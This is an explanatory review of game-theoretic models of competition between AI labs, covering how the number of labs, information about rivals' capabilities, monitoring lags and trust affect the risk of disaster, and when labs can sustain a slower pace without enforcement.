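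Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of survival and strength counts moderately in the contest (an exponent of 3 in Polborn's formula). The risk is then 6.7% with two players and 6.1% with three. With ten, the formula gives 2.6%, but it only ensures that no player can gain from a small change in the strength of its technology. A player could still gain by nearly doubling it. Ruling out such large changes as well raises the risk to 3.4%, about half the risk with two players. If strength is decisive enough, the players drop all restraint, even for a prize that is trivial compared with survival.

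The two models give different results because they assume different prizes. In a race to be first, a lab that doubles its speed doubles its chance of finishing in the next month, however many rivals it has. In Polborn's contest, every player has a product, and additional rivals reduce how much a player gains by making its product slightly stronger. His result fits a market in which several labs sell comparable systems, while the 2026 model fits one in which the first lab to reach AGI takes nearly everything. In both models, one developer is safer than two.

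### Policies other than fewer labs

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, regulation of resources, commitment devices and a cautious public project can each improve welfare in some environments. They claim that a lab that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, and that everyone can end up better off.

In the example, a lab gains by committing to spend less on speed only if the cut is small, even when its rival fully believes the commitment. If one of two labs commits to spending 19% on speed instead of 22.1%, its rival cuts its own speed spending to 21.4%. The committed lab's expected gain rises from $11.6 billion to $11.9 billion, and its rival's rises to $14.3 billion. If the lab commits to 10%, the rival cuts to 19.5%, but the committed lab's expected gain falls to $8.5 billion while the rival's rises to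 $22 billion.

An industry-wide rule can help labs much more. Five labs that each expect to lose $9.4 billion in the race would each expect to gain $4.8 billion under the common rule. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in the UChicago Harris account that this may be why some AI leaders call for regulation while investing billions in development. Firms can want common constraints for selfish reasons because the constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

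Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. This follows from the result that extra resources lower the conditional risk when there are few labs. But it is weaker as a near-term policy, because doubling resources slightly raises the ten-year risk in the example, even with a single lab.

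The case for a public project is that it offers a safer route to AGI and, according to UChicago Harris, encourages private labs to be more cautious. In the example, suppose a public project joins two private labs of the same size, spends 10% on speed and keeps the whole prize if it wins. The private labs now face another rival, so they raise their own speed shares from 22.1% to 23%. The overall conditional risk still falls to 20.7%, because the more careful public project may win. The private labs would slow down only if a safe public success left each of them with more than about $24 billion, for example through access to the technology.

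### The case against consolidation

These models include the risk of disaster and the time until AGI arrives, but not who controls the technology afterwards. A single lab with far more capable AI than anyone else could dominate the economy, and a government that depended on it might be unable to hold it to account. If hospitals, banks and power grids all relied on one supplier, the same fault could also disable them all at once. One recommendation in *Our research*, the research group Forethought's list of its publications, is to buy AI for critical government systems from several independent providers.

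Critics also distrust the motives and effects of intervention. Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings by Doctorow and Horowitz that it could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A limit on the number of labs is especially open to this objection because existing labs would gain most from it. Their support for a limit would be consistent with the model, in which labs want a safer race, but equally consistent with wanting to keep newcomers out.

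Even a single lab would accept more danger than a planner would. In the example, the single lab spends 14.5% of the pool on speed. If a disaster would cost people outside the labs almost $10 trillion and safe AGI would bring them nothing, a planner would spend only 0.5%. If safe AGI would instead bring them $5 trillion, the planner would spend 10.9%. How far the single lab overspends on speed therefore depends on how large the public benefits are.

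The weight given to concentration of power should depend on how likely it is and how bad it would be. Merging the example's two labs into one raises the chance that AGI arrives without a disaster from 77.9% to 85.5%. But suppose that a single lab might then seize permanent control, that this would be as bad as the disaster, and that having two labs would prevent it. The merger would do more harm than good if the chance of such a takeover after a safe arrival exceeded about 9%.

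## Can learning a rival's capability make the race more dangerous?

The models in the last two sections take what labs know about each other as given, so they don't show how that knowledge affects risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) compares well-informed labs with labs that know less, in a race where labs can get ahead by neglecting safety. In its model, labs can take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. This would make openness about capabilities an information hazard, Bostrom's term for true information that does harm when it spreads.

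### Capability minus safety

Each lab in the model has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum µ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the lab with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A lab values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Labs don't care who succeeds when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1. A larger µ means skill matters more and risk-taking matters less.

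In this model, the only drawback of precautions is that they can make a lab fall behind its rivals. A lab without rivals would therefore choose total safety and face no risk of disaster, as would two labs that chose their safety levels together. All the danger comes from competition. In the earlier example, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh's monopolist accepted a 22% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: labs know nobody's capability, not even their own; each lab knows only its own; or each lab knows everyone's. They think the first is close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

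### When labs know each other's capabilities

Suppose the leading lab is ahead of the second by Δ and chooses safety s. The second lab can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It would then win and expect almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)·s. It prefers to overtake when

s − Δ > (1 − e)·s, which means s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. A higher level would let the second lab overtake it.

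With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it chose 0.4 instead, the second lab could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it would prefer a 10% chance of success to none. If the labs are equally capable, neither has a lead that would let it take precautions, so disaster is certain.

When capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average lead is 1/3. With an enmity of 1, the average safety level is therefore 1/3 and the average risk 2/3. The general formula in the report gives the same answer. For n labs and a µ no larger than e, it is

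risk = 1 − µ/(e·(n + 1)),

which comes to 1 − 1/3. Armstrong and colleagues plot their results as curves and do not print these numbers, which come from putting values into their formulas.

A wider range of capabilities lowers the risk because leads tend to be larger. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the leader is at least 1 ahead in a quarter of races and can be completely safe without falling behind. The average risk falls to 5/12, or about 42%.

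### When labs know less

Labs that don't know any lab's capability, including their own, all choose the same safety level. With two labs, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a lab's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth e·s. The cut also makes the lab's AI less safe, which matters in the half of races it would win anyway, so it lowers the lab's expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(2e), again with a maximum of 1.

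If each of two labs knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. Weak labs cut safety the most because they have little chance of winning otherwise, and stronger labs have to cut it in response. The table shows the average risk of disaster with two labs.

| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Labs know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
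|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues go further in their abstract, claiming that danger increases the more labs know about each other's capabilities. The formulas do not fully support this, because learning the rival's capability changes nothing on average in the first row and makes the race safer in the fourth. They acknowledge in the text that openness can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low.

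Openness does worse in the other rows because it makes a different kind of race dangerous. When labs know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak lab wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak falls as 1/µ². When labs know both capabilities, the winner takes large risks whenever the second lab is close behind, even if both are strong. The chance of a close race falls more slowly, as 1/µ.

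Whether labs know each other's capabilities can also determine whether additional labs raise or lower the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two labs to five raises the risk from 9.7% to 22% when labs know each other's capabilities, because some lab is more likely to be close behind the leader. When labs know only their own capability, the same increase lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five are weak.

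### Adding luck to the race

In this model, a lab with the slightest advantage in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which reached a printed journal issue in 2024, replace this rule with a contest in which luck also counts. They write about two states, but the equations apply equally to two labs. A lab's chance of winning is

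P = 1/(1 + exp(−m·gap)),

where the gap is its score minus its rival's. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the winner is a matter of pure luck. As m grows, the race approaches the earlier model, in which the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one.

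Two equally capable labs show what luck changes. At equal scores, a small cut of size ε in safety raises a lab's chance of winning by m·ε/4. This is worth m·ε·e·s/4, and the cut again costs ε/2. The labs therefore settle at

s = 2/(e·m), up to 1.

With an enmity of 1 and m at 4, the labs choose a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0 in the earlier model. When luck decides much of the outcome, cutting corners does less to improve a lab's chance of winning, so even labs that know they are equally capable have less reason to do it.

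When labs have unequal capabilities, each lab's best choice depends on the other's, which gives two equations to solve together. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that these equations have a single solution but no simple formula for it, so they compute it numerically. The next table gives numerical results for an enmity of 1.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Risk if the higher score always wins | Risk if m = 4 |
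|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 39% |
| 1 | 0% | 15% |

Luck makes close races safer and lopsided ones more dangerous. In the last row, the leader takes every precaution, but the other lab, whose safety level is only 0.32, wins 22% of the time.

### Far apart or close together

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, telling labs about each other's capabilities has two opposing effects. Labs may discover that they are far apart, in which case they compete less, or that they are close, in which case they cut corners to gain a small advantage. Whether the race becomes more dangerous overall depends on which effect is larger.

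The first effect is weaker between bitter rivals. In the table, the leader becomes more careful as its advantage grows, but the other lab becomes less careful, because it has little left to lose. If enmity were 0.5 instead of 1, the lab behind by 1 would choose a safety level of 0.76 instead of 0.32, since it would also gain something from the leader's success. Similarly, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, predicts that a laggard that is only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

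Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that whether openness is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on decisiveness, m. In their main illustration, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. When m is above about 6, openness is more dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found for most of their cases. Below that, openness is safer, except that when m is close to 0, labs take full precautions in every condition. Labs that know nobody's capability, including their own, never run a higher risk than labs that know only their own.

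In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that labs should reveal their capabilities early in a technology's development, while progress is still uncertain. They also note that leading AI labs regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which the earlier model would not predict.

### Does luck really reverse the result?

The formula for labs that know only their own capability has a flaw that affects this comparison. It calculates a lab's chance of winning from the gap in capability, but in the contest Emery-Xu and colleagues define, that chance depends on the gap in score, which is smaller because stronger labs choose more safety. The formula therefore overstates how much a lab gains by choosing less safety, and it is exact only in the limit where luck has no effect.

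The error changes which condition looks safer in the paper's main illustration, where m is 4. Solving numerically using scores gives a risk of about 23% when labs know only their own capability. The paper's equations give about 31% when labs also know their rival's, so openness is still more dangerous. The paper's formula puts the first risk at about 36%, which makes openness appear safer. This recalculation, which is not in the paper, removes the illustration's apparent support for a reversal at that level of decisiveness. It covers only one case, so it doesn't show that luck can never reverse the result.

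This does not affect the argument that luck makes openness less dangerous than Armstrong and colleagues feared. In the same illustration, when labs know both capabilities, the risk falls from about 49% without luck to 31% with m at 4. Openness can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low, as the fourth row of the first table shows, and that result does not depend on the flawed formula.

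A second change to the model makes races more dangerous in all three conditions. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety level affect the risk as well, for example because a lab that is behind also runs dangerous tests. Each lab's precautions still lower its chance of winning just as much, but they do less to make its own success safe, so it has a reason to take fewer. Weak labs also have a reason to take more, unless enmity is at its maximum, because their precautions now affect the risk even if they lose. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger, so overall risk rises.

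### Evidence from earlier races

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in October 1957. The United States learned that it was close behind, prioritised its own delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and set off no comparable race, although its relations with both superpowers were hostile. These cases fit the claim that openness speeds up a close race.

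In the missile race of the same period, by contrast, better information might have slowed the American build-up. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

But the missile race is a poor test of the model, because the Air Force was badly mistaken, while labs in the model that don't know a rival's capability still know the correct odds of every possible value. The case shows that openness can correct a false alarm, a benefit the model leaves out. Four or five chosen examples also can't show how often each effect prevails, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying heavily on any one model, including theirs.

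### Seeing capabilities and seeing actions

In *Racing to Ruin*, labs benefit from seeing each other's progress, because a lab that stops at a dangerous level of capability can count on its rival to see this and stop too. This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that openness is a hazard. Fudenberg and Koh point out that Armstrong and colleagues' race is static, so questions about observing a rival's actions don't arise in it. Each lab learns how capable its rival is and then chooses its safety level once, so it can predict its rival's choice but can't see or respond to it.

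If two equally capable labs with an enmity of 1 both chose total safety in a race without luck, each would have an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But a lab that lowered its safety to 0.9 while the other stayed at 1 would be certain to win, with an expected payoff of 0.9. Each lab knows this about the other, so neither can rely on total safety, and both end up with no safety.

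Now suppose the labs know as much about each other's capabilities as before, but each can also see the other's safety level at every moment and match any cut at once. If one lab drops its safety level to 0.9, its rival does too, so its chance of winning is still one half and its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.45. If each lab expects the other to match every cut, neither gains by cutting first, and both can stay at total safety.

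Labs' responses to each other can also reduce safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real labs might reach the dangerous equilibrium through a series of small cuts to safety, each made in response to the last. This can happen if a lab gains something from a cut before its rival responds, so it matters how quickly labs detect each other's actions.

Over a long race, a lab that knows its rival's capabilities can infer much about the rival's actions. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lab's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a rival that can track its capability can also tell how fast it has been going. Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding internal capabilities until deployment makes a slower pace harder to sustain, because a lab can use the delay to build a larger lead before its rival can react.

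Information about a rival's capability can therefore do harm or good, depending on when a lab receives it. Shortly before a final decision that neither lab can take back, a lab that finds out its rival is close mainly learns how much safety it would have to give up to win. While both can still change course, regular capability reports let each lab check whether the other has slowed down and respond if it hasn't. To get this benefit without the hazard, a regulator would ask for continuous reporting that begins well before the labs are close to a decisive system, and would avoid a single comparison just before the end. Keeping capabilities secret throughout would also avoid that comparison, but Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine trust between labs and make agreements harder to reach.

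## What happens when labs see each other late, or doubt each other's rationality?

A lab that reports its progress regularly still leaves its rivals uninformed between reports. If it halts development the day after a report, they may carry on for months without knowing. The main result of *Racing to Ruin* depends on perfect monitoring, which rules out such gaps. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with perfect monitoring and common knowledge of rationality, the capability frontier does not pass the frozen-rival threshold in any equilibrium.

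Fudenberg and Koh then weaken both conditions, so that news that a lab has stopped can arrive late and each lab can suspect that its rival will never stop. In the abstract of an August 2026 revision, they list late news as the first of two forces that push the frontier past the threshold and raise the risk of ruin.

### What stopping is worth

Each of two labs develops at full speed until it stops, and it cannot restart. After one stops, the other learns of it with a random lag. The detection rate ω is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives if it hasn't arrived yet, so the average lag is 1/ω. The news is always true, but it doesn't include when the rival stopped. A lab that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has already stopped.

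Because labs now have to act on beliefs about what they can't see, Fudenberg and Koh use a different solution concept, perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Each lab has to choose the best strategy given its beliefs and update those beliefs by the rules of probability wherever they apply. Fudenberg and Koh prove that at least one such equilibrium exists at every detection rate.

In the example below, the labs have already reached the frozen-rival threshold. Profit growth g is 0.5, the loss b from a rival's progress is 0.25, the hazard rate λ is constant at 1, and the discount rate r is 0.1. Since the hazard rate λ exceeds profit growth g, a lab that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop immediately.

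An income that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate x is worth 1/x in total. For each unit of current profit, this gives three values:

- Both labs stop now. Only discounting reduces the value of their income, so each gets 1/r, which is 10.
- Both race forever. Discounting, the hazard and the rival's progress all reduce the value, and the lab's own growth offsets part of this. Each gets 1/(r + λ − g + b), or about 1.18.
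- One lab stops and its rival never finds out. The lab that stopped no longer grows, but it still faces the hazard and loses profit to its rival. It gets 1/(r + λ + b), or about 0.74.

Stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, but a lab that stops alone without the others noticing does worse than if it had raced.

### How slow can monitoring be?

Suppose one lab stops first and its rival races until it hears the news. In each short period, the lab that stopped collects its profit, and with probability ω·dt the news arrives. The rival then stops, and the lab's income becomes safe and permanent, worth 1/r. Adding this possibility to the previous formula gives the value of stopping first:

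(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + b + ω).

If ω is 0, this is the 0.74 of a stop that nobody notices. As ω grows, it approaches 10. It equals the value of racing forever when

ω = r·g / (λ − g + b),

which is 0.05/0.75, or 1/15. If detection is slower than this, a lab that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop does better by racing too. It gains nothing by planning to stop later either, because it would earn the same as a racing lab until then and face the same comparison when the time came. Both labs racing forever is therefore an equilibrium, and since the hazard never falls, it ends in disaster with certainty.

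The critical rate of 1/15 corresponds to an average lag of 15 units of time. With a hazard of 1, a disaster takes one unit on average. At the critical rate, the news therefore has only a one in 16 chance of reaching the rival before the disaster, yet stopping first is still as good as racing. The example is unusually favourable to stopping because racing has so little value. If the hazard were 0.55, the critical lag would fall from 15 to 6.

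Faster profit growth and greater impatience both raise the detection rate that labs need. A higher hazard lowers it, and so does a larger b, the commercial harm that labs do each other. More commercial harm makes it easier for labs to stop because the harm continues for as long as they race and ends once both have stopped.

The unit of time matters when applying these results to real labs. If one unit is a year, the critical lag in the example is 15 years, and a delay of a few weeks would make little difference. But suppose a lab's progress raised its profit at a rate of 3 a year, its rival's progress lowered that profit at a rate of only 0.05, and the hazard had just reached 3. The critical lag would then be two months, and labs can easily keep a new model to themselves for that long.

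### Labs can still stop together

Slow monitoring makes endless racing possible but not inevitable. Fudenberg and Koh note that equilibria in which both labs stop also exist below the critical rate.

Suppose each lab expects the other to stop today. If it stops today as well, it gets 10. It could instead continue until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. A lab that does this keeps growing and loses no further profit to its rival, so its income is worth

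(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ − g + ω).

At the critical detection rate this comes to 2.5, far less than 10. Waiting is risky because the lab's own development could cause the disaster before confirmation arrives. So each lab stops if it expects the other to stop, however slow the monitoring is.

Below the critical rate, the outcome depends on what the labs expect of each other. A date that both labs treat as the time to stop could be enough to end the race without an enforcer. But if both expect the race to continue, neither can end it by stopping alone.

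### Each lab would rather stop second

Above the critical rate, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium in the example. In every equilibrium, both labs eventually stop unless a disaster happens first. But they may not stop immediately, because the lab that stops second keeps growing until it learns that the other has stopped, while the lab that stops first loses profit. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which continuing hurts both sides but each hopes the other will give up first.

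The next table compares the lab that stops first with a rival that continues until it hears about the stop.

| Average lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second | Advantage of stopping second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 | 2.19 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 9.88 | 9.95 | 0.07 |

When lags are short, the advantage of stopping second shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag, because the second lab has less time to profit from being the only one developing. But while both labs wait for each other, each loses value at a rate of (λ − g + b)/r, or 7.5 per unit of time, however short the lag. With an average lag of 0.1, a joint delay of about 0.08 would cancel out what a lab could gain by stopping second. With an average lag of 0.01, a delay of about 0.01 would be enough. A rational lab will not hold out for long to gain so little, so the labs overshoot the threshold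 by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the average lag.

Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result. A lab that stops at once can secure almost the full value of a joint stop, and the shortfall is at most proportional to the average lag. If the lab expected to lose more than this shortfall by waiting longer, it would stop now. This limits the time until the first lab stops, and the second follows after one more lag on average.

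The proof gives a loose upper limit on the expected overshoot. In the example, this limit applies only if the average lag is below about 0.05, although every equilibrium ends in stopping at any lag below 15. The expected overshoot is at most 0.18 with a lag of 0.01, and at most 0.015 with a lag of 0.001. Because the hazard is 1, these are also upper limits on the extra chance of disaster.

The general result requires the hazard to stay below some fixed limit. In most of Fudenberg and Koh's other examples, the hazard can rise exponentially, so the proof doesn't cover them. A hazard that rises without limit also removes the equilibrium in which both labs race forever, because at some point even a small chance of being noticed makes stopping first worthwhile. That point may come too late to help. With a hazard of 0.2·exp(0.4t) and an average lag of 100, stopping first becomes worthwhile when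 the hazard reaches about 5. By then the cumulative hazard is about 12, so a disaster would almost certainly have happened already.

### A rival that might never stop

So far each lab has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that each lab is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops. They call the second type "crazy", following Kreps and Wilson's 1982 model of firms that fight off competitors. A lab whose leaders did not believe in the danger might behave the same way.

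The results are easiest to state in odds, p/(1 − p). Odds of 1 mean that a lab thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as crazy, and odds of 0.1 mean that it thinks there is about a 9% chance that its rival is rational.

Consider a lab that stops first. If its rival is crazy, the lab gets 0.74 when it could have had 1.18 by racing, a loss of 0.436 before rounding. If its rival is rational, the rival will stop when it hears the news, and the lab gains the difference between the value of stopping first and 1.18. Stopping first is worthwhile if the odds are at least

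0.436 / (value of stopping first − 1.18).

With instant detection, the value of stopping first is 10, so the odds that the rival is rational must be at least 0.436/8.824, or about 0.049, which is a probability of 4.7%. Below that probability, both labs race until disaster in every equilibrium, even though each would immediately see the other stop. One lab has to stop first, and its likely loss to a crazy rival outweighs the small chance that a rational one will follow. Faster monitoring can't lower this threshold any further.

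The two labs could also try to stop at the same moment. A lab that expects a rational rival to stop today can stop as well, or it can continue until it has proof. If the rival is crazy, continuing saves the lab 0.436. If the rival is rational, continuing reduces the lab's payoff from 10 to the value of stopping second. Stopping together is therefore an equilibrium if the odds are at least

0.436 / (10 − value of stopping second).

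This formula holds when the detection rate is at least b, here 0.25. If detection is slower, a short delay tempts a lab more than an open-ended wait for proof. The required odds then stay at 0.074 however long the lag is.

With an average lag of 4, labs need odds of 0.074 to stop together and 0.43 to stop first. These two thresholds create three zones:

- If the odds are below 0.074, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
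- Between 0.074 and 0.43, rational labs may stop together immediately, but they may also race forever. Neither will stop without expecting the other to do so at the same time.
- Above 0.43, stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that is sure to follow if it is rational, so endless racing by two rational labs becomes less likely as trust rises.

In the last zone, the probability that two rational labs race forever is at most (threshold / odds)². With a threshold of 0.43, that is at most about 19% at odds of 1 and less than 0.2% at odds of 10.

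The square arises because endless racing requires both labs to hold out. A rational lab that is still racing will stop if its rival does, which gives the rival a reason to stop first. If one lab is very likely never to stop first, the other does best by stopping, and the race ends. Endless racing is therefore possible only if neither lab is too likely to hold out, and then the chance that both do is small. The limit applies to the worst equilibrium. Rational labs can also stop immediately, as they can in the middle zone.

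### How faster detection can do harm

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also undermines a joint stop. If a lab will soon have proof of whether its rival has stopped, it has less reason to risk stopping without that proof.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with odds of 0.09, which mean that each lab gives its rival about an 8% chance of being rational.

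| Average lag | Odds needed to stop together | Odds needed to stop first | What happens at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.43 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.12 | Every equilibrium races to disaster |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.067 | Two rational labs race forever with a probability of at most 56% |
| No lag | No odds are enough | 0.049 | Two rational labs race forever with a probability of at most 30% |

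The joint stop disappears when the average lag falls below about 2.3, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about 0.56. Better monitoring that brings the lag between these values removes one way of ending the race without providing the other.

With such low trust, however, the joint stop would rarely have prevented a disaster. If the labs' beliefs are accurate, both are rational in only 0.7% of cases, and in every other case a crazy lab keeps racing until there is a disaster. Losing the joint stop therefore raises the chance of disaster from 99.3% to 100%. The harm is much greater if the labs are in fact rational but underestimate each other's rationality.

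The same effect can occur with more trust when the danger is lower. If the hazard is 0.55 and each lab gives its rival a 55% chance of being rational, both labs race in every equilibrium when the average lag is between about 2.8 and 3.4. With a slightly longer lag, rational labs could stop together. Both labs are rational in 30% of cases, so losing the joint stop could raise the chance of disaster from 70% to 100%. The range of harmful lags is narrow, though, and if time is measured in years, detection is slow throughout it.

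In Tan's model, too, monitoring can either calm a race or speed it up. Tan recommends hardware-level monitoring of compute, independent safety audits and interpretability requirements, which would make labs explain how their systems work. Compute monitoring addresses the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model most directly, because a lab that stops a large training run also stops using chips for it. Audits might build more trust if they showed that a lab was able and willing to stop. Where trust is low, a regulator that improves detection gradually could pass through the harmful range, so it would do better to make one large improvement or build trust first.

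### What perfect monitoring contributed

In the baseline result, perfect monitoring made it safe to stop first. The lab that stopped never faced the hazard alone or lost customers to a rival that was still advancing, and the rival had no time to profit from holding out. The labs therefore did not have to agree on a date or stop at exactly the same moment, because either could stop at the threshold and rely on the other to follow.

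Monitoring could sustain a joint stop only because each lab was certain that its rival would respond. If there is any doubt about that and detection is instant, a joint stop no longer holds, because a lab can always wait a moment to see what its rival does. One lab has to stop first, and it needs enough trust in its rival to take that risk.

When the doubt is small, the result hardly changes. If labs with instant monitoring are each 99% sure that the other is rational, the probability that two rational labs race forever is below one in a million. The chance that at least one of the two is crazy, meaning it would never stop, is about 2%. Nearly all the remaining danger therefore comes from crazy labs, and better monitoring between rational labs cannot remove it.

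## Can labs that watch each other keep a slower pace without an enforced agreement?

In *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stops can never start again, so it cannot retaliate if its rival carries on. Real labs can pause and resume development, so in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two labs change speed whenever they like and ask when self-interest alone would keep them at a safe pace. They wrote the paper shortly after Amodei called in September 2026 for labs to pace the frontier, which means slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

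They find that labs that see each other's progress immediately can keep a slower pace without a treaty or a regulator if the danger of going faster is large enough relative to the profit. Within a range of danger levels, though, the same two labs could race instead.

### A moving safety threshold

Each lab chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It advances at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1, so labs can outrun it. (In the formulas of earlier sections, g stood for profit growth.)

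The labs face no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, both labs face a hazard, which may rise with the distance between the frontier and the threshold. In *Racing to Ruin* the hazard came from advancing the frontier and ended when the labs stopped. Here it comes from having systems that are ahead of safety, so labs that pause remain in danger until the threshold catches up with the frontier.

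A lab's own progress raises its profit at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. The examples below use α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate r of 3. They also assume a constant hazard λ whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, unless stated otherwise. For each unit of current profit, two labs that start level on the threshold each get

pacing together: 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400

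racing together: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

If the hazard rises with distance, no single λ describes it, so Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the labs. This lets them state their results for constant and rising hazards with the same two cutoffs.

### Three regimes

The lower cutoff is the hazard at which racing together and pacing together are worth the same to each lab. Racing together raises the growth of each lab's profit by (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5, but adds the hazard λ. If λ is below 0.5, both labs are better off racing. A lab that races gets at least this value whatever its rival does, because a slower rival would leave it with more profit. So neither lab would accept pacing permanently.

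The upper cutoff concerns a lab that is ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows down to the speed of safety, the rival keeps advancing at the same speed, so the leader gives up (1 − g)α = 1 of its own growth. In return, it avoids λ until the rival catches up. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above 1.

This gives three regimes:

- Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
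- From 0.5 to 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and a strategy of racing in every situation is not.

Labs can keep a slower pace only if the hazard from racing is high enough. At a hazard of 0.4 they race, with a 33% chance of disaster in each unit of time, so disaster is eventually certain. At a hazard of 1.1 they can keep a slower pace and face no danger. Two labs choosing a common speed to maximise their profits would also race at 0.4, so competition isn't the cause of the race there, though a planner who counted everyone else's losses might choose not to race.

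Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so labs that could only race at a hazard of 0.3 would be able to pace. Patience has no effect on the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with distance, patient labs are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to the dangerous later part of a race. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises in proportion to distance and the rise is gentle enough, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close safety's speed comes to the labs' maximum.

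### Why neither lab can leave the race alone

At a hazard of 0.9, each lab gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Suppose first that each lab had to set its speed once, permanently. The table shows what each lab would get, with A's value first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| A races | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both paced. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of the AI race as one. The description also fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the labs can respond to each other. If B would answer a sprint by sprinting too, A could not get 0.417. It would have to choose between 0.400 from pacing and 0.345 from sprinting, so it would pace.

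If B will race regardless and the labs are level, A can't hold back the frontier by slowing down, because B will keep advancing it. A still faces the same danger, falls behind, and gets 0.256 if it never speeds up again.

A leading lab can hold back the frontier only until its rival catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and the follower is at 0.10. The hazard rises with distance and its effective value is 0.9. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then races on, the leader's total is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start. If the follower also slows to the speed of safety once it has caught up, their formula gives the leader 0.370. So the leader slows down only if it expects the follower to do the same after catching up.

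Both labs would gain by moving from racing to pacing, and each knows this. But in the racing equilibrium, neither expects the other to respond to its restraint.

### The threat that holds labs to a slower pace

One way to sustain pacing is a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger, in which each lab paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either speeds up. A lab that speeds up gains no lead because its rival responds at once, so it gets 0.345 instead of 0.400.

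The threat to race is credible because racing is an equilibrium in this range. A lab that expects the other to race does best by racing too.

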